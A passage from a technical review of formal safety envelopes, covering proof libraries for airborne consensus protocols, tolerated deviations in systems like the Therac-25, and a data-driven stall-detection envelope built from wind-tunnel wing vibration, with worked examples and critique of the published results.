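A program can at least compare statistical assumptions about delays with live data, unlike the conditions for eventual agreement. The progress envelopes of Paul and colleagues are based on this idea. Their article on ASSURE illustrates it with a made-up protocol that finishes within 8 milliseconds with 98% probability, provided the delays are exponentially distributed with a particular rate. The system is outside the envelope during one interval, because the measured delays are not exponential, and inside it during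 the next, when they are exponential with the required rate.

The group proves its theorems for all parameter values at once, because a measured rate will hardly ever match the one assumed in a proof for one particular rate. Each parameterised proof adds infinitely many pairs to the list, and the live data determine which one applies.

One example in the article shows how easily an assumption can be left out. It states that if transmission and processing delays are both normally distributed, their sum is also normal and the variances add. This is true if the two delays are independent, but the sentence doesn't state that assumption. Suppose the mean delays are 20 and 30 milliseconds, with standard deviations of 3 and 4. If the delays are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 5 and stays under 60 milliseconds about 97.7% of the time. If a congested network slows both together,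 the standard deviation can be as high as 7, in which case the total stays under 60 milliseconds only about 92% of the time.

### Which guarantees survive

The table shows what is left as conditions get worse. "No" means that the proof no longer applies, not that the protocol fails.

| Condition | Synod never agrees on two values | Synod eventually agrees | TAP spreads the result in time |
|---|---|---|---|
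| All the assumptions hold | yes | yes | yes |
| Delays are finite but follow another distribution | yes | yes | no |
| One aircraft fails permanently, but a working quorum and proposer remain | yes | yes | no, if that aircraft has to receive the result |
| Higher-numbered proposals keep interrupting | yes | no | there is no result to spread |
| Messages disappear for good | yes | no | no |
| No quorum of acceptors is working | yes | no | no |
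| Faults corrupt messages | no | no | no |

The third row is perhaps the most surprising. Synod can work without a minority of the acceptors, but TAP waits for a reply from every recipient, and its proof assumes that none of them fails permanently. A single aircraft with a dead radio can therefore keep the others from ever learning that everybody knows the new owners, even though the vote succeeded.

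Engineers would need a different algorithm for the last row. *Mechanically Checked Safety Proof of a Byzantine Paxos Algorithm* covers a version of Paxos for agents that may behave arbitrarily, including by sending false messages. Using it would restore the guarantee in the first column, but the paper contains no formal statement that the algorithm eventually reaches agreement.

### Keeping the proofs separate

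Proofs about airborne networks use a lot of mathematics. To avoid redoing it for each protocol, Paul and colleagues keep it in an open-source Athena library with theories from four domains. General mathematics includes real numbers, limits and integrals. Probability includes random variables and distributions, network theory includes queues and the relay model, and the distributed systems theories include the proof about TAP.

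A higher-level proof uses the theorems below it without relying on how they were proved. If engineers replace the single queue on each aircraft with something else, they have to prove a new theorem about processing delays, but the theory of integrals and the transmission formula stay the same. If the new delays are also exponential, the TAP proof needs only a different rate. Otherwise, someone has to work out the sum again. The theorem about eventual agreement in Synod is unaffected because it doesn't use queues.

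The group reports that getting a library to this point takes several attempts. With each new use, they found that some definition had been too narrow, and they struggled to divide the theories so that people could import one without the rest.

The stall detector became more modular in a similar way. In 2019, a single condition for "no stall" both excluded implausible readings and determined the label. In 2020, Cruz-Camacho and colleagues split it into z-predictability, which requires the reading to be typical of some flight state (to within z standard deviations), and τ-confidence, which requires one label to have a probability of at least τ. The envelope is the region where both conditions hold, and each condition has its own theorem in Agda.

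These theorems are short, since a reading in the overlap is by definition in both regions. Grouping properties by their assumptions is useful when the labels or data change. z-predictability doesn't depend on which flight states count as stalled or how common each state is. If better airflow simulations changed a flight state's label, or an airline supplied realistic figures for how often its aircraft fly at each angle, only the τ-confidence region would move. New wind-tunnel recordings would change both regions, because both use the fitted means and standard deviations.

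Breese and colleagues offer their techniques as a way to reduce the development cost of formal methods, and Paul and colleagues say that building everything from the ground up for each new property could be extremely expensive. Both claims are plausible, but they rest on the group's experience rather than on measurement. To measure the saving, someone would have to prove the same property with and without the library and compare the hours. The closest evidence is an example in the appendix to the Synod report, where one routine step takes dozens of lines to prove by hand, or three calls to SPASS once the group has split it up. This shows how much work automation can save, but not how much the library saves.

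### Assume-guarantee contracts

Like safety envelopes, assume-guarantee contracts pair assumptions with properties. Engineers use these contracts when assembling systems from components, to state what each component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, write the basic form as C‖E ⊨ P, which means component C running together with environment E has property P.

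Contracts follow much the same rules as the list. An engineer can replace a component with one that assumes no more and guarantees no less, and the rest of the system's proofs still hold. One component's guarantee can also meet another's assumption, as TAP's does for *solve*. A chain of these dependencies has to end somewhere, but the one for the Paxos leader is circular.

An envelope adds two requirements to a contract. A program must be able to tell from live data whether the assumption currently holds, and that check must include the fitted model. For example, an envelope that assumes exponential delays needs a test for that assumption, which a contract does not. Engineers can also monitor a contract's assumptions, in which case the two differ little.

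### Computing what a system can tolerate

The Rensselaer group picks an assumption and tries to prove a property from it, which doesn't show whether a weaker assumption would be enough. Meira-Góes and colleagues start from the property and compute all the weakest assumptions of a certain kind under which it holds. They describe the system and its environment as finite sets of states with steps between them. A deviation is a set of extra steps that the environment might take, and the system tolerates it if the property still holds.

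The main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused several deaths. In normal use, a nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses Enter, waits for the message "beam ready", and presses "b" to fire. X-rays are safe only if a part called the flattener is in place. Ordinary model checking finds no fault in either the Therac-25 or its predecessor, the Therac-20, under this procedure.

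The two machines differ when the nurse deviates, for example by typing "e", perhaps pressing Enter, then moving back up with the arrow key and changing the "e" to "x". The Therac-20 tolerates this because its hardware blocks the beam until the flattener has turned into position. The Therac-25 has no such interlock and can fire before then, which is how real patients received overdoses. Meira-Góes and colleagues then changed the model's software to ignore all keys from "beam ready" until the flattener is in place. Using their tool, they found that the repaired machine was exactly as tolerant as the Therac-20.

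There is often no single largest deviation. Two extra steps may each be harmless alone but dangerous together, so the tool returns every set of steps that can't be enlarged without breaking the property. It found four such sets for each of the Therac models. In the list, these are four alternative assumptions for the same property. The property holds if the nurse's behaviour fits within any one of the sets, but she can't safely combine steps from different sets.

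Meira-Góes and colleagues also used the method to compare two properties of a voting machine. In the model, a corrupt official waits for a voter to leave without confirming, then goes back and changes the vote. The stricter property requires that the official can never select, vote or confirm, and the weaker one requires only that he can never confirm. The machine tolerates exactly the same deviations under both, because whenever the official can confirm, he can also select and vote. The researchers suggest asking for a password at the confirmation step.

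These answers take a lot of computation. The Therac environment has five states and nine actions, so it has up to 225 possible steps and up to 2²²⁵ sets of steps. The algorithm avoids trying every set, but its running time still grows exponentially in the worst case, and the plain version hit the five-minute time limit on every case study. With a shortcut that skips redundant sets, each case took under five seconds. The largest case, a pump for pain medicine, had 105 controller states.

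In its current form, the approach does not extend to the stall detector. It needs a finite number of states and covers only safety properties, and probabilistic systems are left to future work. The formal safety envelope can handle a continuous signal and a model fitted to data, but there is no comparable guarantee that its assumptions are the weakest possible.

Meira-Góes and colleagues use their results to compare designs before anyone builds them, but a monitor could also use the tolerated sets on a working machine. On the Therac-25, no tolerated set covers the whole sequence of keys that leads from electrons back to X-rays. The nurse completes that sequence before pressing "b", so a program watching the keyboard would have time to block the beam.

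## Computing the boundary of an envelope from data

The method for the Therac-25 searches a finite set of steps, but signal energy can take any value on a continuous scale, so the boundaries of a stall envelope must be calculated. Cruz-Camacho and colleagues published a method for this in 2020 and extended it to several sensors in 2023.

### The model

The model is a list of flight states. For each state θ it contains:

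- a normal distribution for the signal energy, with mean μ_θ and standard deviation σ_θ
- a label, "stall" or "no stall"
- a probability p(θ) that the wing is in that state.

The wind-tunnel recordings can't be used to estimate how likely each state is, because the experimenters decided how long to hold the wing in each one. The group assumes that all n listed states are equally likely, so p(θ) = 1/n. The user then chooses z, which limits how unusual a reading may be, and τ, the minimum probability a label needs.

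The 2023 paper contains a two-state model that is small enough to work through by hand. One state has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the other has mean 3 and standard deviation 1.4, and they are equally likely. Cruz-Camacho and colleagues call the states blue and red and use them to explain accuracy, with intervals picked by hand. Here, blue stands for "no stall" and red for "stall", with z = 3 and τ = 0.9. (Real signal energies are never negative, but the arithmetic is the same.)

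### z-predictability

A reading x is z-predictable if the model contains at least one flight state θ for which

μ_θ − zσ_θ < x < μ_θ + zσ_θ.

In the example, the "no stall" interval runs from −3 to 3 and the "stall" interval from −1.2 to 7.2. A reading passes if it falls in either interval, so the z-predictable region runs from −3 to 7.2.

In 2020 the group wrote that around 99.7% of measurements are z-predictable for z = 3. That is the share for a single normal distribution, and Cruz-Camacho and colleagues point out in their 2023 supplement that several overlapping intervals cover at least as much. In the example, a reading just above 3 from the non-stalled wing is outside the non-stalled interval but inside the "stall" one. The two intervals together cover 99.86% of the readings.

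This overlap also helps faulty sensors pass. The group treats an unpredictable reading as a possible error, but a predictable one may be an error too. If a sensor gets stuck at 5, it passes every time, because 5 is an ordinary reading for the stalled wing.

The code in the supplement includes a version of the test for a batch of n readings, which could catch some of these faults. The batch's mean has to be close to some state's mean μ, and its average squared distance from μ has to be within zσ²√(2/n) of that state's variance σ². A sensor stuck at exactly 3, the stalled mean, has an average squared distance of zero, which is too low to pass in a large batch. But for z = 3, the lower limit is negative if the batch has fewer than 18 readings, so the stuck sensor passes.

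### The probability of stall

The second test needs P(stall | x), the probability that the wing is stalled given the reading. The model supplies the reverse, which is how likely each reading is in a given state. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(stall | x) = f(x | stall) · P(stall) / f(x).

The f's are probability densities. The denominator adds up the ways to get the reading x, one for each flight state:

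f(x) = Σ_θ f_θ(x) · p(θ),

where f_θ is the bell curve for state θ. For the numerator, the group averages the curves over the states the wing might be in if it is stalled, and then uses Bayes' rule again:

f(x | stall) = Σ_θ f_θ(x) · P(θ | stall) = Σ_θ f_θ(x) · p(θ) · P(stall | θ) / P(stall).

When this goes into the first equation, P(stall) cancels:

P(stall | x) = Σ_θ f_θ(x) · p(θ) · P(stall | θ) / Σ_θ f_θ(x) · p(θ).

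P(stall | θ) is the label, 1 for a stalled state and 0 for any other. If all the states are equally likely, p(θ) cancels, and P(stall | x) is the total height of the curves for stalled states at x, divided by the total height of all the curves at x.

At x = 0, the "no stall" curve has a height of 0.399 and the "stall" curve has a height of 0.029, so the probability of no stall is 0.399/(0.399 + 0.029), or 0.93. At x = 1, the heights are 0.242 and 0.103, and the probability of no stall is 0.70.

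### τ-confidence and the three outcomes

The classifier returns one of three outcomes:

- "stall" if P(stall | x) ≥ τ
- "no stall" if 1 − P(stall | x) ≥ τ
- "uncertain" otherwise.

A classification is τ-confident if it is not "uncertain". The user has to set τ above 0.5 so that the two labels can't both qualify. The definition allows τ = 1, but then no reading qualifies, because a bell curve never reaches zero.

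With τ = 0.9, the reading of 0 gets "no stall" and the reading of 1 is uncertain. Cruz-Camacho and colleagues describe 1 − τ as the risk of misclassification. More precisely, it is the highest risk the classifier accepts for any one reading, and most readings carry less. If the model is right, about 4% of the "no stall" labels and 1.5% of the "stall" labels within the example's envelope are wrong.

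### Why the envelope needs both tests

The safety envelope is the set of readings that are both z-predictable and τ-confident. The table applies both tests to five readings.

| Reading | Distance from "no stall" mean | Distance from "stall" mean | P(stall given x) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10σ | 9.3σ | 99.9% | outside, not predictable |
| 0 | 0σ | 2.1σ | 6.7% | inside, "no stall" |
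| 1 | 1σ | 1.4σ | 29.8% | outside, uncertain |
| 4 | 4σ | 0.7σ | 99.9% | inside, "stall" |
| 10 | 10σ | 5σ | almost 100% | outside, not predictable |

Without τ-confidence, the envelope would include the reading of 1, because it is ordinary for both states. Without z-predictability, the envelope would include the reading of 10, labeled "stall", even though it is five standard deviations from the stalled mean, much like the reading of 30 in the earlier example.

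The reading of −10 is on the far side of the "no stall" mean from the "stall" mean, yet the formula gives a 99.9% probability of stall. This is because the "stall" curve is wider, so it is higher than the "no stall" curve far enough out in either direction.

To find the edges of the envelope, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two curves:

ln(f_stall(x) / f_no stall(x)) = 0.245x² + 1.531x − 2.632.

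A probability of 0.9 means one curve is nine times as high as the other, so the edges are where this expression equals ln 9 or −ln 9. Solving the two quadratics gives 2.31 and 0.27, plus two negative solutions that lie outside the z-predictable region. The envelope therefore has a "no stall" part from −3 to 0.27 and a "stall" part from 2.31 to 7.2. With hundreds of flight states, the equation is no longer a quadratic, and engineers have to find the edges numerically. A program that only needs to classify one reading can apply the two tests directly, without finding the edges.

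This envelope is much larger than the one from the 2019 rules, which require a "no stall" reading to be more than 3σ from every stalled mean. Under those rules, the "no stall" part would run from −3 to −1.2 and contain 11% of the non-stalled wing's readings, compared with 61% here. But the probability of no stall is lower at the edge of this envelope, 90% at 0.27 compared with 98% at −1.2.

### Choosing z and τ

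Raising τ shrinks the envelope from the middle outwards. In the example, with z = 3:

| τ | "No stall" part | "Stall" part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | −3 to 1.12 | 1.68 to 7.2 |
| 0.80 | −3 to 0.73 | 1.99 to 7.2 |
| 0.90 | −3 to 0.27 | 2.31 to 7.2 |
| 0.95 | −3 to −0.21 | 2.58 to 7.2 |
| 0.99 | −3 to −1.80 | 3.14 to 7.2 |
| 0.995 | none | 3.37 to 7.2 |

At τ = 0.95, the envelope no longer contains 0, the most typical reading of a wing that isn't stalled. At 0.995, the "no stall" part of the envelope is gone, because the data don't support a probability of no stall above about 99.3% for any reading. With τ above that limit, the only possible label in the envelope is "stall".

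Raising z moves the outer edges outwards and can close gaps between the intervals of different flight states. The next table shows the effect of raising z for a single flight state with one reading per second. The last column gives the upper edge of the "stall" part in the example.

| z | Share of readings within zσ | A healthy reading falls outside about once every | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
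| 2 | 95.4% | 22 seconds | 5.8 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 6 minutes | 7.2 |
| 4 | 99.994% | 4 hours | 8.6 |
| 6 | 99.9999998% | 16 years | 11.4 |

In 2020, Cruz-Camacho and colleagues suggested a z between 2 and 6, which discards at most about 5% of the data, and a τ of around 95% or more. In 2023, they advised against a z above 3 or a τ below 0.65. They reasoned that a large z lets in rare readings, some of which may be unsafe. With z = 6, the reading of 10 in the example would be inside the envelope with a "stall" label.

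The paper's cautionary example is z = 9 with τ = 0.5001. In the two-state model, these settings would accept almost every reading from −9.6 to 15.6. Readings just either side of 1.40 would get opposite labels, each with a probability barely above 50%.

The 2023 procedure is to choose the smallest z that doesn't lose much quality, then search for the best τ. The group's quality score isn't enough to choose z, because it generally has no peak as z grows. In the searches at fixed airspeeds, the score was highest at z = 4, which is above the group's limit. The demonstration program in the supplement also uses z = 4.

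The 2023 advice seems better founded, at least for the upper end. The percentages in the table assume that the bell curve is accurate many standard deviations from the mean, and ninety readings per flight state are too few to confirm that. But with z = 3, a healthy system would leave the envelope about ten times an hour. The right choice depends on how disruptive those exits are compared with accepting a bad reading, which can't be determined from recordings of the wing.

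### Several sensors

With two sensors, a measurement is a pair of signal energies, and checking each energy separately can miss a fault. If the two normally rise and fall together but one is high while the other is low, something is probably wrong, even if each reading is ordinary by itself.

The 2023 method measures how far a pair lies from a flight state's mean with the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

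where x and μ are now lists with one number per sensor. Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains each sensor's variance and, for each pair of sensors, how strongly they vary together. A measurement is z-predictable if D < z for at least one flight state. For two sensors, the formula becomes

D² = (u² − 2ρuv + v²) / (1 − ρ²),

where u and v are the two readings' distances from their means, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the sensors. If ρ = 0.9 and both readings are two standard deviations high, D is 2.05. If one is two high and the other two low, D is 8.9, far outside any sensible limit. With a single sensor, D is simply |x − μ|/σ, so the test is the same as before.

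The points with D < z form an ellipse around each mean, and the z-predictable region is the union of these ellipses. The formula for P(stall | x) stays the same, except that each f_θ is now a bell-shaped surface over the plane. The group illustrated this with two weakly correlated sensors out of eight, because strong correlation makes the ellipses so narrow that they look like lines on the plots.

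The same z covers less of a distribution as the number of sensors grows. In two dimensions, the share of measurements with D < z is

1 − e^(−z²/2),

which is 98.9% for z = 3, compared with 99.7% in one dimension. With all eight sensors, the share would be only about 66%, so a healthy wing in a single flight state would produce unpredictable measurements a third of the time. To cover 99.7% again, z would have to be about 3.4 for two sensors and 4.9 for eight. The advice to keep z at or below 3 comes from the group's one-sensor results and doesn't carry over.

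More sensors also mean more numbers to fit. With eight sensors, each flight state needs 8 means, 8 variances and 28 covariances, all estimated from the same ninety or so measurements.

In the two-sensor version of the published Agda code, the covariance matrix mistakenly has σ₁ and σ₂ on its diagonal instead of the variances σ₁² and σ₂², and its inverse has the same error. If both standard deviations are 0.1 and the sensors are uncorrelated, a reading three standard deviations off in one sensor gets a distance of 0.95 instead of 3. The group's four theorems concern the one-sensor envelope, so proving them would not expose the error.

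### What moves the boundary

The edges also depend on what goes into the model.

The formula divides all the probability among the listed flight states. Suppose the wing can also stall in a way that nobody recorded, with the same distribution of readings as the "no stall" state. If the three states are equally likely, the probability of no stall at x = 0 should then be 48% instead of 93%. Both tests would still pass, because neither includes any data from the missing state.

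A list can also be too broad. A signal energy of 1 probably indicates a stall at an airspeed of 6 m/s, but probably doesn't at 20 m/s. If a model pools all airspeeds, it can become uncertain whether that reading indicates a stall.

The boundary depends even on how the recordings are spaced. Every state has the same probability, so the prior probability of stall is the fraction of listed states labeled "stall". If the group had recorded a second "no stall" state almost identical to the one in the example, this fraction would fall from a half to a third. The upper edge of the "no stall" part would then move from 0.27 to 0.67, although the wing had not changed.

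The uniform prior can reverse a reading's label. At x = 2.35, the "stall" curve is about ten times as high as the "no stall" curve. If the two states are equally likely, the probability of stall is 91%, so the reading is inside the envelope and labelled "stall". If the wing is stalled only 1% of the time, the probability of *no* stall is 91%, so the same reading is still inside the envelope but labelled "no stall". The general 2023 definition allows any prior over the states, and Cruz-Camacho and colleagues list better-informed priors as future work.

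The labels set P(stall | θ) to either 0 or 1. That may be too definite for a flight state at the onset of stall, where the simulation could produce either outcome. The Agda code stores the label as a real number, so the label could be 0.8, for example, without any change to the formula. In the two-state example, P(stall | x) could then never exceed 0.8, so the "stall" part of the envelope would disappear at τ = 0.9.

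The method also treats the fitted means and standard deviations as exact. A standard deviation estimated from ninety normally distributed readings is typically off by about 7%, which would move the outer edge at 7.2 by about 0.3.

If the readings aren't normally distributed, a weaker guarantee about z still holds. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 88.9% of readings from any distribution with a finite variance lie within three standard deviations of the mean. No similar guarantee holds for P(stall | x), which depends on the heights of the curves, including the tails. At x = −2.99, just inside the envelope, the probability of no stall is 99.3%. Suppose one reading in a hundred from the stalled wing is an outlier that could land anywhere between −10 and 10. The probability of no stall at −2.99 then falls to 89.6%, so the reading should be outside the envelope. A 90-second recording would contain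 about one such outlier.

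## Size and error of the envelopes for a wind-tunnel wing

The group's measured envelopes all come from one model wing that Stanford University researchers built and tested. *A Stochastic Global Identification Framework for Aerospace Vehicles* (Kopsaftopoulos, Nardari and colleagues, 2016) describes a carbon-fibre and fibreglass wing for a small drone, with 148 tiny sensors in its upper skin. Thirty-two are piezoelectric discs about 3 millimetres across, and the rest measure strain or temperature.

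The 2023 paper gives the span as 0.86 metres, but this is only the length from root to tip. The stated aspect ratio of 7.32 is the full span divided by the chord, the distance from the front edge to the back edge. With a chord of 0.235 metres, the full span must be 1.72 metres.

### The recordings

The researchers mounted the wing in a wind tunnel and recorded its vibration, holding the angle of attack and airspeed constant in each run. They tested every whole-number angle from 0° to 18° at each of 14 airspeeds, for a total of 266 runs. The highest airspeed was 22 m/s, or about 80 km/h.

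Each run produced a 91-second signal from each sensor, sampled 1,000 times per second. The group filtered out vibrations above 80 Hz and computed the signal energy in each one-second window. The stall model uses only the mean and standard deviation of those 91 energies, which reduces each sensor's 91,000 samples per run to two numbers.

The vibration gets stronger as the wing approaches stall. At 11 m/s, however, Kopsaftopoulos and colleagues saw no evident increase between 13° and 15°, so signal energy may be more useful for detecting a stall than for measuring its depth.

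The publications report different airspeeds. The 2016 and 2023 papers both give a range of 9 to 22 m/s in steps of 1 m/s, yet some of the 2023 paper's main results are for 6 m/s. In 2020, Cruz-Camacho and colleagues listed the recorded airspeeds as 6, 8 and 10 to 22 m/s, but not 9.

A table in the 2016 paper may explain this. For each airspeed, it lists the Reynolds number, which is proportional to speed for a given wing and air. The value is 155,000 at 10 m/s and rises by about 15,500 for each extra metre per second. But the value for "9 m/s" is 124,000, which fits 8 m/s. The slowest of the 14 airspeeds was therefore probably 8 m/s, and the recordings at 6 m/s were probably an additional series. If so, the group's best results come from runs outside the 266 it describes.

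The models don't use the full grid either. The 6 m/s model covers angles from 1° to 18°, and the 20 m/s model stops at 12°. In the 2020 paper, the plot for all airspeeds shows flight states numbered up to about 231.

### The stall labels

The stall labels come from airflow simulations, which agreed with the load-cell readings. The 2016 paper describes simulations with XFOIL, a program that analyses only the wing's cross-section, without the flow around its tip. In these simulations, stall began at about 12° in slow air and at larger angles, up to 16°, in faster air.

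That is hard to reconcile with the 20 m/s model. The model must include at least one stalled state, because its classification error would otherwise be zero. But its angles go no higher than 12°, and according to the XFOIL results, a wing at 20 m/s should not stall at those angles. The labels for 20 m/s may come from other simulations. If they are wrong, the envelope is wrong too, even if the distributions fit well.

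### Coverage, accuracy, error and quality

The group uses four measures to compare envelopes:

- Coverage is the probability that a reading falls inside the envelope.
- Accuracy is the probability that a reading falls inside and gets the right label.
- Error is the probability that a reading falls inside and gets the wrong label.
- Quality is accuracy × (1 − error)^w, where w sets how heavily errors count.

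Coverage is therefore accuracy plus error. Accuracy here is the share of all readings that are labeled correctly, counting those that get no label in the total, rather than the usual share of labels that are right. An envelope that labels 70% of readings, all of them correctly, has an accuracy of 70%.

In the two-state example from the previous section, non-stalled readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and stalled readings have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Suppose the program labels readings from −1.6 to 1 "no stall" and readings from 1.5 to 4.6 "stall". It then correctly labels 78.7% of the non-stalled readings and 73.1% of the stalled ones. Since the states are equally likely, the accuracy is the average of the two, 75.9%. The program mislabels 6.7% of the non-stalled readings and 7.6% of the stalled ones, so the error is 7.1%. The coverage is the sum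 of the accuracy and the error, 83.0%.

Cruz-Camacho and colleagues compare these intervals with two alternatives. Wider intervals raise the coverage to 99.9% but also raise the error to 10.4%. More carefully placed intervals keep the accuracy at 75.9% and cut the error to 3.7%. With w = 10, the quality is 36% for the original intervals, 30% for the wider ones and 52% for the carefully placed ones.

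The group chose w = 10 because it discouraged envelopes with "too much" error while still giving good accuracy. This choice nearly determines the best τ, the minimum probability that a label needs. Suppose an envelope is already close to perfect, and engineers enlarge it to take in a small share m of readings, each with a risk r of a wrong label. Accuracy rises by m(1 − r) and error by mr, so quality changes by about

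m(1 − r) − 10mr.

This is positive only if r is below 1/11, so the best τ is about 10/11, or 0.91, for any wing. The group's search found 0.908 at 6 m/s and 0.897 at 20 m/s. With w = 100, the same calculation would give about 0.99, so the optimal τ mostly reflects how bad the designer considers a mistake to be.

The error measure also weights missed stalls and false alarms equally, although a missed stall is usually much worse for a pilot.

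### Results for one sensor

The table shows the group's results at the highest-quality settings. The share of labels that are wrong is the error divided by the coverage.

| Model | Coverage | Error | Share of labels that are wrong | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 99.5% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 98.1% |
| 20 m/s | 93.8% | 0.88% | 0.94% | 85.1% |
| Airspeed unknown | 73.6% | 3.34% | 4.5% | 50.0% |

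At 20 m/s, the accuracy is 92.896% and the error is 0.877%, so the quality is 0.92896 × 0.99123¹⁰ = 0.92896 × 0.9157 = 0.851.

At one reading per second, an error of 0.13% means a wrong label about every 13 minutes, provided the wing spends equal time in every flight state. At 20 m/s, there would be one about every two minutes, and with the airspeed unknown, one every 30 seconds. A control system that reacted to every label would have trouble at any of these rates. Averaging over several seconds might help if the wrong labels are independent.

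Lowering z from 4 to 3 at 6 and 20 m/s would reduce the coverage by at most 0.27 percentage points, because a reading that passes at 4 but fails at 3 must be more than three standard deviations from the mean of its own flight state.

### Why the airspeed matters

In the plots, the readings reach about 2 at 6 m/s and about 10 at 20 m/s. This is why a reading of 1 suggests a stall at 6 m/s but not at 20 m/s, and why a model that pools all airspeeds is often uncertain.

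With z = 2 and τ = 0.99, the envelope for unknown airspeed contains no readings between about 1 and 12. A wing that stalled at 20 m/s would hardly ever produce a reading above 12, so it would hardly ever be labeled "stall" at these settings.

The good results in the table need the airspeed, and aircraft normally get it from pitot-static sensors, which measure air pressure. This weakens one of the method's attractions, because Paul and colleagues present stall detection from wing vibration as a way to do without those sensors, as well as angle-of-attack sensors and gyroscopes.

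A wrong airspeed reading could also be worse than no reading. Suppose a wing is stalled at 6 m/s with a signal energy of 1, but the airspeed sensor reads 20 m/s. The program would then use the 20 m/s model, in which an energy of 1 probably means "no stall". That energy could be well inside the model's envelope even though the label would be wrong.

### Results for two sensors

Using more sensors is another way to tell the flight states apart. The group's two-sensor results use sensors 1 and 7, but choosing a different pair made no significant difference.

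| Model | Settings | Coverage | Error | Share of labels that are wrong | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | z = 3, τ = 0.99 | 99.6% | 0.011% | 0.011% | 99.5% |
| 20 m/s | z = 3, τ = 0.99 | 91.8% | 0.047% | 0.05% | 91.4% |
| Airspeed unknown | z = 2, τ = 0.90 | 80.0% | 0.99% | 1.2% | 71.4% |

At 20 m/s, the error with two sensors is about a nineteenth of the error with one, but the second sensor doesn't account for all of the reduction. The one-sensor envelope used a τ of about 0.90, and raising it to 0.99 would have reduced the error even without a second sensor. Quality is a fairer comparison. Two sensors scored higher in every case, even though the one-sensor scores were the best found in a search and Cruz-Camacho and colleagues did not optimise the two-sensor settings.

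The improvement is clearest when the airspeed is unknown. Coverage rose and error fell. A stricter τ can't explain the rise in coverage, because it only shrinks the envelope. Perhaps the two sensors respond differently to airspeed and angle, so two readings together narrow down the flight state better than one.

The two-sensor numbers are also less exact than the one-sensor results. The group calculated the one-sensor figures directly from the bell curves, but for two sensors it drew random readings from the fitted distributions and counted how many fell in each region. An error of 0.011% is about one reading in 9,000, so a reliable estimate needs many times 9,000 draws.

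### Adding flight states with Gaussian process regression

Gaussian process regression can fill the gaps between the recorded flight states. It fits a smooth curve to the measured points and predicts a normal distribution instead of a single value at each position along the curve. Ahmed, Amer and colleagues used it in *Data-Driven State Awareness for Fly-by-Feel Aerial Vehicles via Adaptive Time Series* to predict the wing's signal energy from the flight state. They tried one version with the same spread everywhere and another in which the spread can vary.

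Cruz-Camacho and colleagues used a version with varying spread and sampled 100 distributions from it to build larger models. They published results for two airspeeds.

| Airspeed | Distributions | Coverage | Error | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m/s | from the wind tunnel | 65.5% | 0.20% | 64.0% |
| 14 m/s | from the regression | 81.5% | 0.49% | 77.2% |
| 17 m/s | from the wind tunnel | 66.6% | 0.23% | 64.9% |
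| 17 m/s | from the regression | 80.9% | 0.37% | 77.6% |

At 14 m/s, the share of wrong labels roughly doubled, from 0.31% to 0.60%, but coverage grew enough to raise the quality.

Most of that gain may come from the unusual choice of z = 0.3 for all four envelopes. At that setting, the interval around each flight state contains only 24% of that state's own readings. Such narrow intervals leave many gaps between a few widely spaced states, but merge into one continuous interval when there are 100 closely spaced distributions. Raising z would also close the gaps, and the 20 m/s envelope with z = 4 reached 93.8% coverage without any artificial data. Comparing the two models at z = 3 would be more informative.

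At each airspeed, the group also tested the two models differently, scoring the wind-tunnel model against the wind-tunnel distributions and the regression model against its own artificial distributions. The regression model's score therefore measures how well the envelope suits those distributions, which may not match the wing.

Cruz-Camacho and colleagues say they show only two airspeeds because the regression can overfit, or follow accidental features of the data. They mention the same trend in preliminary results for other airspeeds, including 6 and 20 m/s. Most of their theorems also apply to the artificial distributions, but only if we assume that a wind tunnel would have produced the same ones. For a flight state at 7.5°, for example, someone would still have to check that the wing behaves as the curve predicts.

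### No test on fresh measurements

The main weakness of all these results is that Cruz-Camacho and colleagues calculated them from the fitted distributions, not from measurements kept back for testing. An error of 0.13% therefore means that 0.13% of readings would get the wrong label if the readings followed the fitted bell curves and the flight states were equally likely.

The smaller the error, the more it depends on the far ends of the curves, where the data are thinnest. If one reading in a hundred at 6 m/s didn't follow its bell curve, and half of those readings got the wrong label, the error would be about 0.6%, five times the published value.

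The group could do a first check with its existing recordings by fitting the distributions to part of each run and classifying the rest. The 6 m/s model has 18 flight states with 91 readings each, or 1,638 in total. Even if all of them were available for testing, the model's predicted error of 0.13% would mean only about two mistakes, too few to distinguish it from an error of 0.2%. The model for unknown airspeed has about 231 states, so its predicted error of 3.34% would mean some 700 mistakes and would be easy to confirm or refute.

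Windows from the same run may also share features that a new run would not repeat, so it would be better to record the same flight states again on another day. The group could also build the envelope without the data for one angle, say 7°, and count how many of those readings it still accepts and labels correctly. This would test the envelope on a flight state that was not recorded, and an aircraft is in such states almost all the time.

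Even a successful check of this kind would apply only to this wing in this tunnel. In flight, gusts can also shake the wing, but in the model, only a change of flight state can account for high signal energy.

### Later tests

The Rensselaer group has since built other wings. *Data-Driven State Awareness and Health Monitoring for Next Generation Intelligent Systems* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024) presents wind-tunnel data from a wing with an aluminium skin, 3D-printed ribs and 48 sensors. The group recorded 192 flight states for 128 seconds each, at angles from 0° to 15° and airspeeds from 8 to 20 m/s. The vibration again grew stronger as the wing approached stall, which is some evidence that the effect isn't peculiar to the Stanford wing.

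They used these data to estimate the airspeed and angle of attack from the vibration, but did not calculate an envelope's coverage or error. If the wing's own sensors can supply the airspeed, the program could choose the right fixed-airspeed model without a pitot-static sensor, although any error in the estimate would affect that choice.

In the group's work on rotorcraft, Paul and colleagues describe a program that detects a different fault, the failure of one of a hexacopter's six rotors, by checking whether roll, pitch and yaw leave their 99% confidence intervals. They developed it on simulated flights at 5 m/s in light, moderate and severe turbulence, which the wind-tunnel data lack. However, the article has no coverage or error figures for these simulations.

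*Aerodynamic State Estimation of a Bio-Inspired Distributed Sensing UAV*, by Ward, Mukherjee and colleagues, describes wind-tunnel tests of a drone with pressure sensors at high angles of attack and with sideslip, where the air comes partly from the side. The flight states in the Stanford grid differ only in airspeed and angle of attack, so they don't include sideslip.

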